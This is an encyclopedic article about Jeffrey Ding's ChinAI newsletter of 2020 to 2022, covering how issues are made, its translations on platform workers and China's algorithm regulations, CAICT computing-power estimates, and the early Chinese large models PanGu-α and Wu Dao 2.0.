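# The ChinAI Newsletter from 2020 to 2022

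## What ChinAI was and how an issue was made

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, translates Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Ding started it in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford and sends it out most weeks through the email platform Substack. An issue usually centres on one Chinese text, anything from a government white paper to a humour blogger's post about AI failures. Ding summarises the text in the email and links to a fuller translation. Between 2020 and 2022 he moved from Oxford to Stanford and then to George Washington University, and the readership passed 10,000. In those years the Chinese government set out to regulate the country's large internet companies, and Chinese laboratories began to train very large neural networks. ChinAI covered both developments through Chinese writing from the time.

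The newsletter grew out of an internship. In a 2021 podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding recalled that he was taking a master's degree in international relations when the Centre for the Governance of AI, then a new research group at Oxford, advertised for interns and listed Chinese as a preferred skill. His family had moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three, and he had learned Chinese at home, in weekend classes and as a major at the University of Iowa. At Oxford he began a report on China's AI development and found Chinese texts that few Western analysts had worked through. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Ding translated chapters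 of it and emailed them to about ten friends. They liked the translations, and he began sending the emails weekly.

Ding's CV lists a predoctoral fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) for 2020–2021 and a postdoctoral fellowship there for 2021–2022, both joint with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. It then lists an assistant professorship at George Washington University from 2022. CISAC's profile page, *Jeffrey Ding*, confirms the postdoctoral post and the move to Washington. At the time of the McKinsey interview he was doing the first fellowship remotely from his parents' home in Iowa and still had to write his Oxford dissertation. The newsletter's bylines don't reliably show where he was working in a given month. In June 2021 Ding signed as both an Oxford doctoral candidate and a Stanford fellow, but in September 2021 the byline listed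 only Oxford again, and Stanford returned in 2022.

### The case for translating

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the feed of the audio edition, Ding presents the project as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are Chinese and are already sharing what they know in Chinese. He grants that reporters on the ground and China specialists also have important things to offer.

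Ding argues that this service matters because English speakers are not otherwise reading this material, while Chinese researchers and journalists routinely read English sources. He calls this a language asymmetry. In an essay looking back on 2018, which the technology news site TechNode republished, he gave examples of how quickly English-language material reaches Chinese readers. Chinese outlets translated and analysed a report on the malicious use of AI within a day or two of its appearance. They did the same for breakthroughs at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and for an op-ed on human-centred AI by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Ding attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology outlets, some of which he thought were outpacing Western ones in content and scale.

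Others had noticed the same thing. TechNode's podcast episode *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) credits the point to Andrew Ng, former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who had made it years before. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey, said his own institute's English reports turned up on Weibo, a Chinese social network, well before it could finish its official translations. The examples are concrete and nobody in these exchanges disputes the pattern, but the evidence is anecdotal, and neither Ding nor Chui gives figures for how much is translated in each direction.

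In the 2018 essay, Ding's best example of what English readers missed is Tencent. Headlines that year reported that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. But Li Guofei, a respected writer in China's investment community, had interviewed Tencent insiders and reported in a long Chinese-language essay that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as private property. According to Li, the department that ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could not see the WeChat team's data, and "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. One essay based on interviews does not establish how good Tencent was at AI, but it describes problems that spending totals do not show. Ding thought that missing such information was a significant reason why Western observers kept overrating Chinese capabilities.

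In *ChinAI #144*, published in June 2021, Ding made the argument again, this time against Bob Work, a former second-in-command at the Pentagon and vice chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Work had told an Atlantic Council audience that Chinese citizens were optimistic about AI, whereas films and books had conditioned Americans to be more fearful. He mentioned that he had never been to China and was relying on people who had. Ding first looked for evidence in Work's favour and found some. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm. But about a fifth had answered "don't know", far more than in the United States, and the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet. Ding concluded that he did not know which public was more optimistic. He then suggested, with heavy sarcasm, that anyone curious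 about Chinese opinion might try reading translations of what Chinese people write. The point is fair within limits. Translated articles can show that a sweeping claim is too simple, but measuring how common a view is takes surveys, which Ding himself had to use.

He also expected the newsletter to lose its purpose if it succeeded. "Once that asymmetry is gone, there's no use for me," he told McKinsey's interviewer. By 2021 he saw the gap closing a little. The news site Protocol had reporters who read Chinese, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington was publishing reports with 30-page appendices of translated excerpts, and DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, was doing similar work. Ding still thought far less information moved from Chinese into English than from English into Chinese.

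### The parts of an issue

An issue starts when Ding chooses a Chinese source. He draws on government departments, think tanks, established media and what Chinese readers call "self-media", meaning accounts that individuals or small teams run on social platforms. He says he picks something on AI that he "really enjoyed reading that week". The humour post in #144 came to him through a WeChat link and already had more than 100,000 views. For an issue in 2019 he followed a tip from another newsletter. The article in #184, about programmers who reach the age of 35 at big technology companies, came from Caijing ELaw, a WeChat account on internet governance that he was coming to like.

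*ChinAI #157*, from September 2021, follows the usual order. Ding begins with his running joke, a line that completes the phrase "Greetings from a world where…", and an appeal for subscriptions. Next comes the feature translation, here an article about young people who try to escape the algorithms that choose what they see online. In a context note before the translation, Ding names the publisher, the nonfiction platform Truman Story, and links to the Chinese original. To show why the subject matters, he also cites a figure of 5.1 hours a day for the time Chinese internet users were spending in apps.

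The key takeaways follow and make up most of the email. In this list, Ding retells the article, quotes lines of it in translation and adds context that a foreign reader would lack. The young people in the story had met in a group on Douban, so he explains that Douban is something like Goodreads, IMDb and SoundCloud in one, with discussion groups attached. He also cites another website's report about a crackdown on feminist groups there and admits that he had wrongly neglected the platform. Near the end he asks readers for their own tactics and mentions that he has deleted Instagram. The list is livelier than a plain abstract, but it mixes the Chinese author's reporting with Ding's additions, and a reader who wants to know exactly which is which has to open the translation.

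A link below the takeaways leads to that translation in a public Google document, where readers can comment. The issue ends with "Four to Forward", a list of recommended reading that need not relate to the feature. In #157 the four items were DigiChina's commentary on China's draft rules for recommendation algorithms, news coverage of a study of US economic-espionage prosecutions, a technical report by the researcher Eric Drexler on how machines might represent meaning, and a newsletter about Chinese literature in English.

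Ding sometimes changes the format. Issue #144 opens with the reply to Bob Work and closes with "One to Open", a single link to Ding's first journal article, written with Allan Dafoe. In #184 he fills all four places with his favourite issues of the past year.

### Money and readers

Paying for ChinAI is optional, and subscribers who pay get the same content as everyone else. Ding calls this a "Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model". The money keeps the newsletter open to all and pays outside contributors. Ding told McKinsey's interviewer in 2021 that he had introduced the option the year before. He seems to have misremembered, since an August 2019 issue already opens with the same appeal for support.

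In the McKinsey interview, Ding put the readership at about 8,500. By August 2021 it was over 9,000. *ChinAI #184*, the fourth-anniversary issue of 2022, announced that the list had passed 10,000 and thanked more than 180 paying subscribers, so a little under 2 percent of readers were covering the cost for the rest. *Jeffrey Ding*, a biography on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the total as more than 12,000 in early 2023 and says the subscribers include leading policymakers, scholars and journalists in the field. Speaker biographies often make such claims, but the commission had already called Ding to testify in 2019, so some people in government were certainly aware of his work.

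### One selector and unofficial translations

The method's weakness is that it relies on one person's judgment. He reads widely in Chinese, picks a text he likes and recommends it to thousands of readers, who mostly cannot see what he passed over.

His picks also follow his own research. Ding studies AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose benefits arrive slowly as whole industries reorganize around it. Factories first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after owners rebuilt the floor around individually driven machines. This view leads him to look for AI in mundane settings. He told McKinsey's interviewer about an article he had translated, which discussed a company in Chengdu and the use of computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1 percent,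 compared with 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. Ding called this "unsexy AI" and thought it was as important as facial recognition, though it would never make a newspaper's front page.

This is the background to Ding's brief defence of "slow news" in #184, where he wrote that he keeps harping on the need for it and for topics that, by design, do not attract the masses. His defence is a good answer to the worry that a newsletter will chase whatever is popular, but it does less to address the worry about selection, because the choice of unglamorous topics still depends on one man's taste, which can change. Ding said in 2021 that he had begun with great-power competition and had since grown more interested in how people and algorithms interact, for instance among food-delivery drivers. If ChinAI carried more articles about workers in those years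 than before, his change of interests is part of the reason, and the increase is not by itself evidence that debate in China moved the same way. He can also translate only what Chinese writers manage to publish and keep online, which he does not control and which is subject to crackdowns like the one on Douban groups that he described in #157.

In the same paragraph of #184 that celebrated the 10,000th subscriber, Ding warned that newsletters dominated by one "(often male) voice can be detrimental if they get too big". He had been trying for some time to bring other people in. In August 2019, he shared the translation work for *ChinAI #61* with a first-time contributor, Ryan Soh, and asked two specialists to look over the issue. It covered social credit blacklists, the Chinese lists of people whom authorities deem untrustworthy. Jeremy Daum, of Yale Law School's China center, pointed the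 translators to a second, more detailed article. Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, clarified terms of art and checked Ding's analysis. Ding said he wanted someone to edit every issue this way, but that does not seem to have become routine. He credits Zixian Ma with help on the technical passages of #148, but names no outside checker for the features in #157 or #184.

At the head of his version of *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* by Anne (2024), Ding describes his translations as "informal and unofficial", gives all credit for the original to its author, and lets others share excerpts as long as they cite him. He left four paragraphs of that article untranslated. He marked the gap and summarised what was missing, but the newsletter still linked to the document as a "full translation". Readers who need the exact wording can consult the Chinese original, which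 Ding links to.

Some translation choices have no right answer. The joke in #144 relies on 人工智障, a pun on the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" in which the character for wisdom becomes the start of a phrase meaning intellectual disability. Ding translated it as "Artificial Challenged Intelligence". He had considered "artificial unintelligence", which reads better in English, but rejected it because he feared it would equate disability with stupidity. He explained his reasoning in the issue, so readers could judge the choice for themselves.

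Ding returned to the subject of translation in March 2024. In *ChinAI #258*, he featured Anne's article, in which a professional translator shows Google Translate and ChatGPT both misreading the academic phrase "limited evidence". He compared his work to soup noodles from a hole-in-the-wall shop and asked readers to keep reminding him not to get too big.

Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* was still running in 2026; its archive has a "Year 8" issue from that April. By then readers had some say in which articles it featured. In *ChinAI #365*, Ding picks and previews ten recent Chinese articles and asks subscribers to vote for the next feature. Votes from paying subscribers carry extra weight.

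## Platform companies, their workers and the rules on algorithms

Late in 2020 the Chinese government began to punish internet companies whose growth it had encouraged for years. Regulators cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba. They later fined the food-delivery company Meituan $530 million in an antitrust case and the ride-hailing company Didi $1.28 billion after a year-long investigation. According to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), the party-state disliked the influence and independence that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had gained by controlling so much information and commerce.

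ChinAI's main contribution on this subject was a few translated articles about people who used the platforms, worked for them, or worked under similar software elsewhere. The articles describe grievances that the government's new rules on algorithms addressed and some that they did not, but they do not explain why Beijing acted when it did.

### Workers under algorithms

The most influential account of platform work was an investigation of food-delivery riders, which the magazine Renwu published on September 8, 2020 after six months of research. It reached English readers through Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about Chinese capitalism, rather than through ChinAI. By the time Chuang published its translation that November, the original Weibo post had 3.16 million views.

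Two companies, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, controlled almost 98 percent of a delivery market with 6 million riders. Their software assigned each order and set its time limit. Renwu reported that the limits forced riders to speed and run red lights to avoid fines for lateness, and that the suggested routes sometimes went against traffic or through walls. The companies responded within a day. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers volunteer to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as passing the problem to the customer. State media joined in the criticism, but police detained riders who tried to organise strikes.

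More than a year later, Seow and Zhang (2021), in *Battle the algorithms*, described a Meituan rider who delivered a meal exactly on time. A glitch registered him as late, and the app immediately fined him half his earnings.

For issue #127, Ding translated *Algorithmically-Monitored Workers* (Liu, 2021), an article about software that manages staff in more ordinary companies than the platforms. The business magazine Caijing published it on January 12, four months after Renwu's investigation. Its best-known case is a foreign-owned electronics factory in Wuxi, where managers introduced a new system in 2019. More than 20 cameras film the workshop, and the software compares the time a worker spends on each component with a prescribed time. Workers swipe a card whenever they leave the room, and any absence of more than 15 minutes goes on file with the video. At the end of the month, the company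 adds to or deducts from wages accordingly. One worker exceeded the limit for a bathroom break by three seconds and lost 50 yuan. When the workshop supervisor, Wu Hao, took up the complaint, the human resources department told him that exceeding the limit by even one second counted.

Wu still officially had the final say on appraisals, but his superiors sided with the software because they thought a machine could not make mistakes, whereas he might have personal feelings. At a company in Guangzhou, a marketing manager's employee saved at least 80,000 yuan by simplifying a process, but the system docked the employee several hundred yuan for missing paperwork. When the manager complained, her bosses said a few hundred yuan did not justify spending hundreds of thousands to change the algorithm. They eventually agreed to give the employee a quarterly bonus to make up for the fine.

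Much of what the supervisors had lost was discretion. Wu missed being able to give a worker half a day off for a family emergency without using up leave. He also missed the days when relatives from his hometown begged him to hire their children and workers quietly asked him for lenient appraisals. Liu concedes that the new arrangement might seem fairer. Workers who had not been on good terms with their supervisor may have welcomed the change.

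The evidence is mostly individual testimony. Sixth Tone's *When Your Manager Is Inhuman*, a separate and shorter English version of the article, mentions that the interviewees asked for anonymity, so the names in Ding's translation are presumably pseudonyms. Liu also ran one direct test, using a borrowed employee card from a large state-owned power group in Beijing for a day to pass through gates, eat in the canteen and shop. The company's internal platform showed the time and cost of everything. An employee there said the company saved nearly a million yuan a year by deducting money for suspicious absences from year-end bonuses, where people would not notice 80 or 100 yuan missing. A law professor, Liu Deliang, told Caijing that such monitoring was inhumane but did not infringe privacy in the legal sense.

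A marketing director at a company that developed the software said that clients often cared more about the label of digitization, which could bring them government subsidies, than about whether the system worked.

### Programmers past 35

Ding also translated articles about better-paid staff. The feature in ChinAI #184, published in 2022, begins with Yang Xi, a 38-year-old programmer whose short video about his negotiated resignation from a big internet company had gone viral. Colleagues tease programmers nearing 40 that it is time to become Didi drivers or Meituan couriers. Older programmers write more refined code, but those with families can no longer work extreme overtime, and few can expect promotion. According to a former head of global recruitment at Huawei, the path from middle to senior management is very narrow.

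The joke about Didi is close to Yang's own life. He had been driving for Didi on his commute since 2017 and by 2022 earned most of his income from investments and side jobs. He called his old work "moving bricks". Xia Bingqing, a scholar at East China Normal University who did fieldwork in the industry, argues that work at the largest companies became more standardized and repetitive as the industry centralized. She compares it to an assembly line. The everyday Chinese term for a big technology company, 大厂, which also means "big factory", came from this comparison.

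The article's figures come from Maimai, which reported in April 2022 that more than 40 percent of employees over 35 who left large technology companies went to promising small and medium-sized firms, and another 38.2 percent started businesses. The figures do not measure how many people employers had pushed out. Xia also points out that civil-service recruiters reject applicants over 35 too, sometimes explicitly, so the problem is not limited to the internet industry.

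A few months earlier, ChinAI issue #172, *Debunking AI Salary Myths*, had featured an article on pay from the technology site Huxiu, written under the name utada. In 2016 investors had told Huxiu that China's top computer-vision start-ups were offering AI experts 3 million yuan a year. By 2021, headhunters said, pay was still rising sharply in autonomous driving but had levelled off or fallen in fields such as speech and text recognition.

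Utada attributes the decline in AI salaries to a growing supply of workers. Universities had opened AI laboratories, vocational colleges had added AI courses, and even cram schools for children taught the subject. Yet Lagou, a recruitment platform, estimated that China was short of 1.7 million algorithm engineers, and its index of demand for AI talent had risen 103 percent in a year. A shortage could persist despite the growing supply if new graduates lack the skills that employers want, but a recruitment platform also has an interest in reporting one. The issue's subtitle, a question about why AI salaries are declining in China, implies more than the evidence in the issue supports. The headhunters described a split between subfields, and competition for talent was moving to semiconductors, where firms wanted even new graduates of second-rate universities.

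### Users who tried to get away

*Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, ChinAI issue #157 from September 2021, covers the Douban group "Anti-Technology Dependence". A' Bi, a third-year graduate student at Central South University in Changsha, founded the group that May after reading a paper about the working conditions of food-delivery workers under algorithms, which gave her the idea. By the time of the article, the group had nearly 16,000 members.

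A' Bi began by hiding her phone so that she could read, study and do crafts. Once she got used to it, time felt "slow enough to clearly feel her own existence". Another member uninstalled their social apps and then grew anxious about missing hot topics. A' Bi thought that most people don't really need to follow current events but fear being left behind by those around them.

Xia Xi, who used to analyse big data and now drives about 100 kilometres a day in Shanghai testing autonomous cars, worried more about surveillance. Whenever her phone updated, she checked every app's permissions. She also shared a shopping account with her partner and mother-in-law so that the platform's data would mix three people's tastes. She suspected apps of listening to her conversations. The article cites a Huxiu video claiming that eavesdropping is of little use for targeted advertising but very useful for developing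 voice software.

Two other members changed how they used the platforms. Chen Zi felt that a flood of personalized content had not made her world bigger. She subscribed to news through RSS, which delivers posts from sources the reader has picked, and used the big platforms as search tools: Weibo for trending topics, Douban for opinions and WeChat for clear explanations. She then logged the events she wanted to follow in a table. Stan used only the web versions of Weibo and Douban, because they were slow enough to stop him from scrolling endlessly.

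These tactics take time and some technical confidence, and people who joined a group against technology dependence, which itself met on a platform, are hardly typical users. But the article shows how much work it took in 2021 to use a Chinese app without its recommendations, which a survey of attitudes would probably miss. Meituan riders did not have even these options, because leaving the app meant losing their jobs.

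### From draft to law

The issue appeared a few weeks after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, proposed rules on this subject. Ding recommended DigiChina's translation of the draft and the commentary by three specialists. He seems to have left the legal texts to DigiChina and kept ChinAI for other material.

The CAC released the draft on August 27, 2021 and took comments until September 26. During the comment period, the CAC and eight other departments set a goal of building a wider system for governing algorithm security in about three years, according to a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Four agencies, including the ministries for industry and public security, published the final rules on January 4, 2022, and the rules took effect on March 1.

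The rules define recommendation algorithms broadly, covering software that generates, personalizes or ranks content, filters searches, or dispatches work. Readers can compare the draft with the final text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) and its version of the final rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

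| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| User tags | Users can choose, revise or delete them | Users can choose or delete tags aimed at their personal characteristics |
| Discriminatory or biased tags | Explicit ban | No explicit ban |
| Major effects on a user | The user may demand an explanation and a remedy | The company must explain and bears liability under the law |
| Dispatched workers | The company must ensure workers' rights and interests | The company must protect rights such as pay, rest and vacation |
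| Maximum fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Both versions require a company to offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop making them immediately. In the draft, the fine applied only to other parts of the article, but the final rules extended it to the whole article.

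The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", terms the rules do not define. Within 10 working days of launch, the provider must send the regulator its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish. If the paperwork is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app. As written, this step only checks that the filing is complete and does not approve the algorithm, although the rules separately require a security assessment.

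In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), the commentary that Ding recommended, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that control over tags would achieve much. She gave the example of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, where explicit tags are a small part of how the app chooses videos, and a user's watching times, follows and clicks matter at least as much. Toner thought most users' only option would be to turn personalization off entirely, and that few would want to, because the recommendations are what make the app enjoyable.

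Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, noted that the rules leave out algorithms used by government bodies. He also called the proposed maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, minimal for companies with billions in turnover. The final limit is more than three times as high, but still small for companies of that size.

The worker clause is more specific in the final text than in the draft, but its penalties are weaker than those for the clauses on users. A company that breaks it does not face the fine in these rules, and officials have to deal with it under other laws. The rules apply to internet information services, so they probably do not cover the cameras in Wu Hao's workshop. Readers who learned about algorithmic management from ChinAI's translation of Liu's article could easily have expected broader protection than the government gave.

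### What the apps changed

The clearest change was in food delivery. In July 2021, before the CAC's draft appeared, the market regulator, the CAC and five other bodies told platforms to set and judge deliveries using a "moderate algorithm" with looser time limits instead of the "strictest algorithm". Once the CAC's rules covered dispatching too, Meituan and Ele.me had to file their systems. According to its public entry, Meituan calculates four possible delivery times and displays the longest on the order page. According to Ele.me's entry, it does not use the minimum time, and riders can request more time in difficult conditions.

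The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and a longer delivery estimate shown to customers does not prove that riders were safer. An employee at one of the two companies gave Sheehan and Du's account some support, confirming that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. The July notice and the public anger after Renwu's article probably did more to cause this than the CAC's vaguer clause, but the filing system made the companies' promises public.

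Sheehan and Du conclude that foreign analysts should follow influential Chinese media, academics and public debate as well as official documents. The Renwu article came out eleven months before the draft, so someone following that debate would have had early notice of the worker clause. This is a good argument for what ChinAI does, although it is easier to pick out the decisive article afterwards. Liu's report on monitored staff, for example, described a related problem just as vividly, but no equivalent clause followed in these rules.

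CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* is a translation of an article from March 2, 2022 by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who had tried the new settings for turning off personalized recommendations on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao. Xiong welcomed the rules but had trouble finding the switches in several major apps, despite knowing what to look for. With personalization off, Zhihu's "Select" page showed no more than three new items a day, repeated old ones, and never included anything from the site's list of most popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalized feed dull on purpose, and proposed requiring companies to ask users' permission before personalizing anything.

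Xiong also explains why regulators would struggle to audit these systems. A company may hold thousands or tens of thousands of facts, called features, about an ordinary user, from age and phone model to past purchases. Software then uses past behaviour to predict what the user will read or buy, and deleting a tag removes only one of its inputs. In the simplest method, linear regression, each feature has a weight that an auditor can look up. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of calculation, and the values in between often correspond to nothing in the real world, so even its engineers may not know why it made a given prediction.

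Jing Daily (2022) reported that the CAC began an enforcement campaign on April 8, 2022, that would run until December and include on-site inspections of large and influential platforms. The campaign aimed to protect users' rights and to make algorithms follow "mainstream values", so the same rules served both consumer protection and control of public opinion. Fortune's *China's big tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022) covered the regulator's publication of details of 30 algorithms that August.

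### Later uses of the filing system

The filing system outlasted the campaign against the platforms. The government's next rules covered "deep synthesis", AI that produces synthetic media such as deepfakes. In separate work for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan describes how the two regulations created and then amended the algorithm registry. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners traces the filing requirements in China's later measures on generative AI and on labelling AI content to the 2022 rules.

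In November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on generative AI filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), used the same test of public-opinion properties or social-mobilization capability to decide which services must file or register. By October 31, 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services. Another 955 apps and functions that call on an already filed model had registered with local offices through a lighter procedure. These totals exclude ordinary recommendation algorithms. An app must still show its users a number, and must now also name the model it uses.

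App stores have begun to build the procedure into their own systems. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that same month that Apple had added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps they distribute in mainland China.

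## Think-tank reports and early large models

Ding was translating think-tank reports before ChinAI existed. His first emails to friends contained chapters of the book by CAICT and Tencent. "We built this newsletter on white papers," he wrote years later in ChinAI #312. CAICT's white papers are research reports that survey a technology, gather statistics on it and recommend policies. They have no legal force, and they are not formal statements of government policy, as white papers are in many countries.

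CAICT's reports are still a good guide to official and industry thinking, because CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and works closely with companies. A later CAICT report, which Ding featured in ChinAI #343, had four authors with ties to CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Foreign readers can learn from such reports which problems people near the ministry take seriously and what they call them. The reports are weaker evidence of what the government will do, because CAICT can recommend things that nobody adopts. CAICT also has some reason to present the industry as important, since it serves the industry ministry.

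In July 2021 CAICT and a research institute of the e-commerce company JD.com published a white paper on trustworthy AI, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. It sets out five requirements for AI systems: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and fair treatment of different groups of people. CAICT wanted developers to build these in from the design stage and called for common standards and testing. A month later, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included a duty to explain automated decisions, but the timing alone doesn't show that CAICT influenced the regulator.

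### Counting China's computing power

Issue #159, from autumn 2021, was called "White Paper on China's Computing Power". It almost certainly covered CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which had come out that September and which CSET also translated. Ding later listed #159 among his favourite issues of the year, commenting only that "an informative white paper will always find a home here".

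CAICT set out to estimate how much calculation all the large computers in China could do at once. The unit is the exaflop, a billion billion arithmetic operations a second, which CAICT equates to about two million ordinary laptops. No one keeps a register of every machine, so CAICT worked from sales. It assumed that a server lasts six years, multiplied the number of servers shipped in each of the past six years by the average power of a server that year, and added up the results. It did the same for the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and called their total "intelligent computing power". For supercomputers it relied mainly on published rankings. These were the results for 2020:

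| Type of computing power | World (exaflops) | China (exaflops) | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (servers) | 313 | 77 | 26% | 43% |
| Intelligent (AI chips) | 107 | 56 | 52% | 19% |
| Supercomputers | 9 | 2 | 20% | 31% |
| Total | 429 | 135 | 31% | 36% |

China's total computing power had grown 55 percent in a year, compared with 39 percent worldwide. The share provided by AI chips rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 41 percent in 2020, and CAICT expected it to reach 70 percent by 2023.

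These figures are rough. They leave out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, as well as personal computers and phones. They measure the machines' maximum capacity, so an idle server counts as much as a busy one. The published shares also don't always match the published totals. For example, 77 exaflops is about 25 percent of 313, not the published 26 percent.

CAICT's table gives China 52 percent of the world's AI computing power, well over twice the American share. These figures reflect where CAICT thought the chips were, but provide little information about who could make them or cut off the supply. CAICT also reports that Nvidia, an American company, had about 95 percent of China's market for AI server chips in 2020. Chinese firms such as Inspur and Huawei assembled most of the country's servers, but more than 96 percent of the servers sold used the x86 processor design, which the American companies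 Intel and AMD dominate. CAICT describes this dependence as a serious "chokepoint" problem.

The white paper's economic argument is weaker than its survey of hardware. CAICT claims that each yuan invested in computing power generates three or four yuan of economic output, and notes that 17 of the 20 countries with the most computing power are also among the 20 largest economies. But rich countries can afford more servers, so this correlation would exist even if data centres did nothing for growth. CAICT also ranks the provinces, with Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai at the top, and says it hopes to support policymaking in each province, so provincial officials who wanted a data centre could have used the white paper to help make their case.

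### Electricity and emissions

Ding had covered the environmental impact of this hardware some months earlier. ChinAI #136, from March 2021, featured an article on carbon neutrality by Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. The article reported that data centres used 2 percent of China's electricity in 2018 and produced 87 percent of Tencent's carbon emissions. It also cited a forecast that information and communications technology would account for more than 14 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2040.

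According to Leiphone, Chinese technology companies lagged behind American ones in setting clear dates for carbon neutrality. Ant had promised net-zero emissions by 2030, Alibaba and Tencent were using liquid cooling in data centres, and Baidu was powering some of its data centres with solar cells. Ding added that a Greenpeace report from that January had found only one Chinese firm, the data-centre operator Chindata, with a target date for using entirely renewable energy. He thought the subject was worth following because training large AI models takes so much energy. He wanted "transparent, verifiable action" more than announcements.

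The electricity figure is from 2018, before any of the large Chinese models described below existed, so it covers the power the industry was already using when the race to build them began, not the power used to train them. Electricity also affected where China put its computers. CAICT's white paper describes a national project called "eastern data, western compute", which moves computing to western provinces where land and power are cheaper.

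### PanGu-α

Training teaches a large language model to predict text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network. In 2021, people often used the number of parameters as shorthand for how advanced a model was. They compared new models with GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had announced in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. In April 2021, PanGu-α became the first Chinese model to exceed that number, with about 200 billion. Ding devoted ChinAI #141, "The PanGu Origin Story", to notes from a discussion of the model on Zhihu.

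English-language coverage, such as VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, credited PanGu-α to Huawei. But *PanGu-α Introduction*, a page by the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab (PCNL) in Shenzhen, says that the lab led the joint team. Huawei did play a large part, as the team trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors, using Huawei's software framework, at a computing centre called Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II. CAICT's white paper mentions the same centre as an example of the AI infrastructure that local governments and companies were building together.

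The two models were similar in size, but the Chinese one was trained on much less text. Clark (2021) pointed out in *Import AI 247*, a newsletter by OpenAI's former policy director, that the Chinese team had collected 1.1 terabytes of text, about twice as much as OpenAI, but had trained its largest model on far less of it. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a review Ding later wrote with Jenny Xiao of Columbia University, reports that the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion.

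Training PanGu-α also took less computation than training GPT-3, at 796 petaFLOP/s-days compared with about 3,650. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Ding and Xiao treat PanGu-α as a case in which a shortage of computing power held a Chinese model back. Their other example is Alibaba's PLUG, a model with 27 billion parameters, whose developers had planned to train it for 120 days but stopped after 35.

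A country's stock of AI chips is a poor guide to how many of them one laboratory can connect and keep running for weeks. If all the AI chips that CAICT counted in China had worked together at full speed, they could have completed PanGu-α's training in about 20 minutes. But no one could have run them that way, because they belonged to many owners who were using them for other things.

### Wu Dao 2.0

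In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute sponsored by the science ministry and the city of Beijing, presented Wu Dao 2.0. BAAI said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. At the time, Feng's news report *US-China tech war* described it as the world's most sophisticated language model, ahead of those from Google and OpenAI. Tsinghua University, whose professor Tang Jie led the project, called it the world's largest.

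The two parameter counts measure different things. GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token it reads or writes. The 1.75 trillion figure describes a sparse model. The introduction to Eye on AI's *Episode #091*, a podcast interview with Tang, also calls it sparse. Sparse models of this kind use a design called mixture of experts, which divides parts of the network into many sections called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a model with 100 experts of 10 billion parameters each has a trillion parameters in total. If the router picks one expert per token, processing a token takes about as much calculation as in a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

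Adding more experts can still help, because the model can store more information, but it takes far less computation than enlarging a dense model. Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao estimated that training it took less than 2 percent of the computation used for GPT-3.

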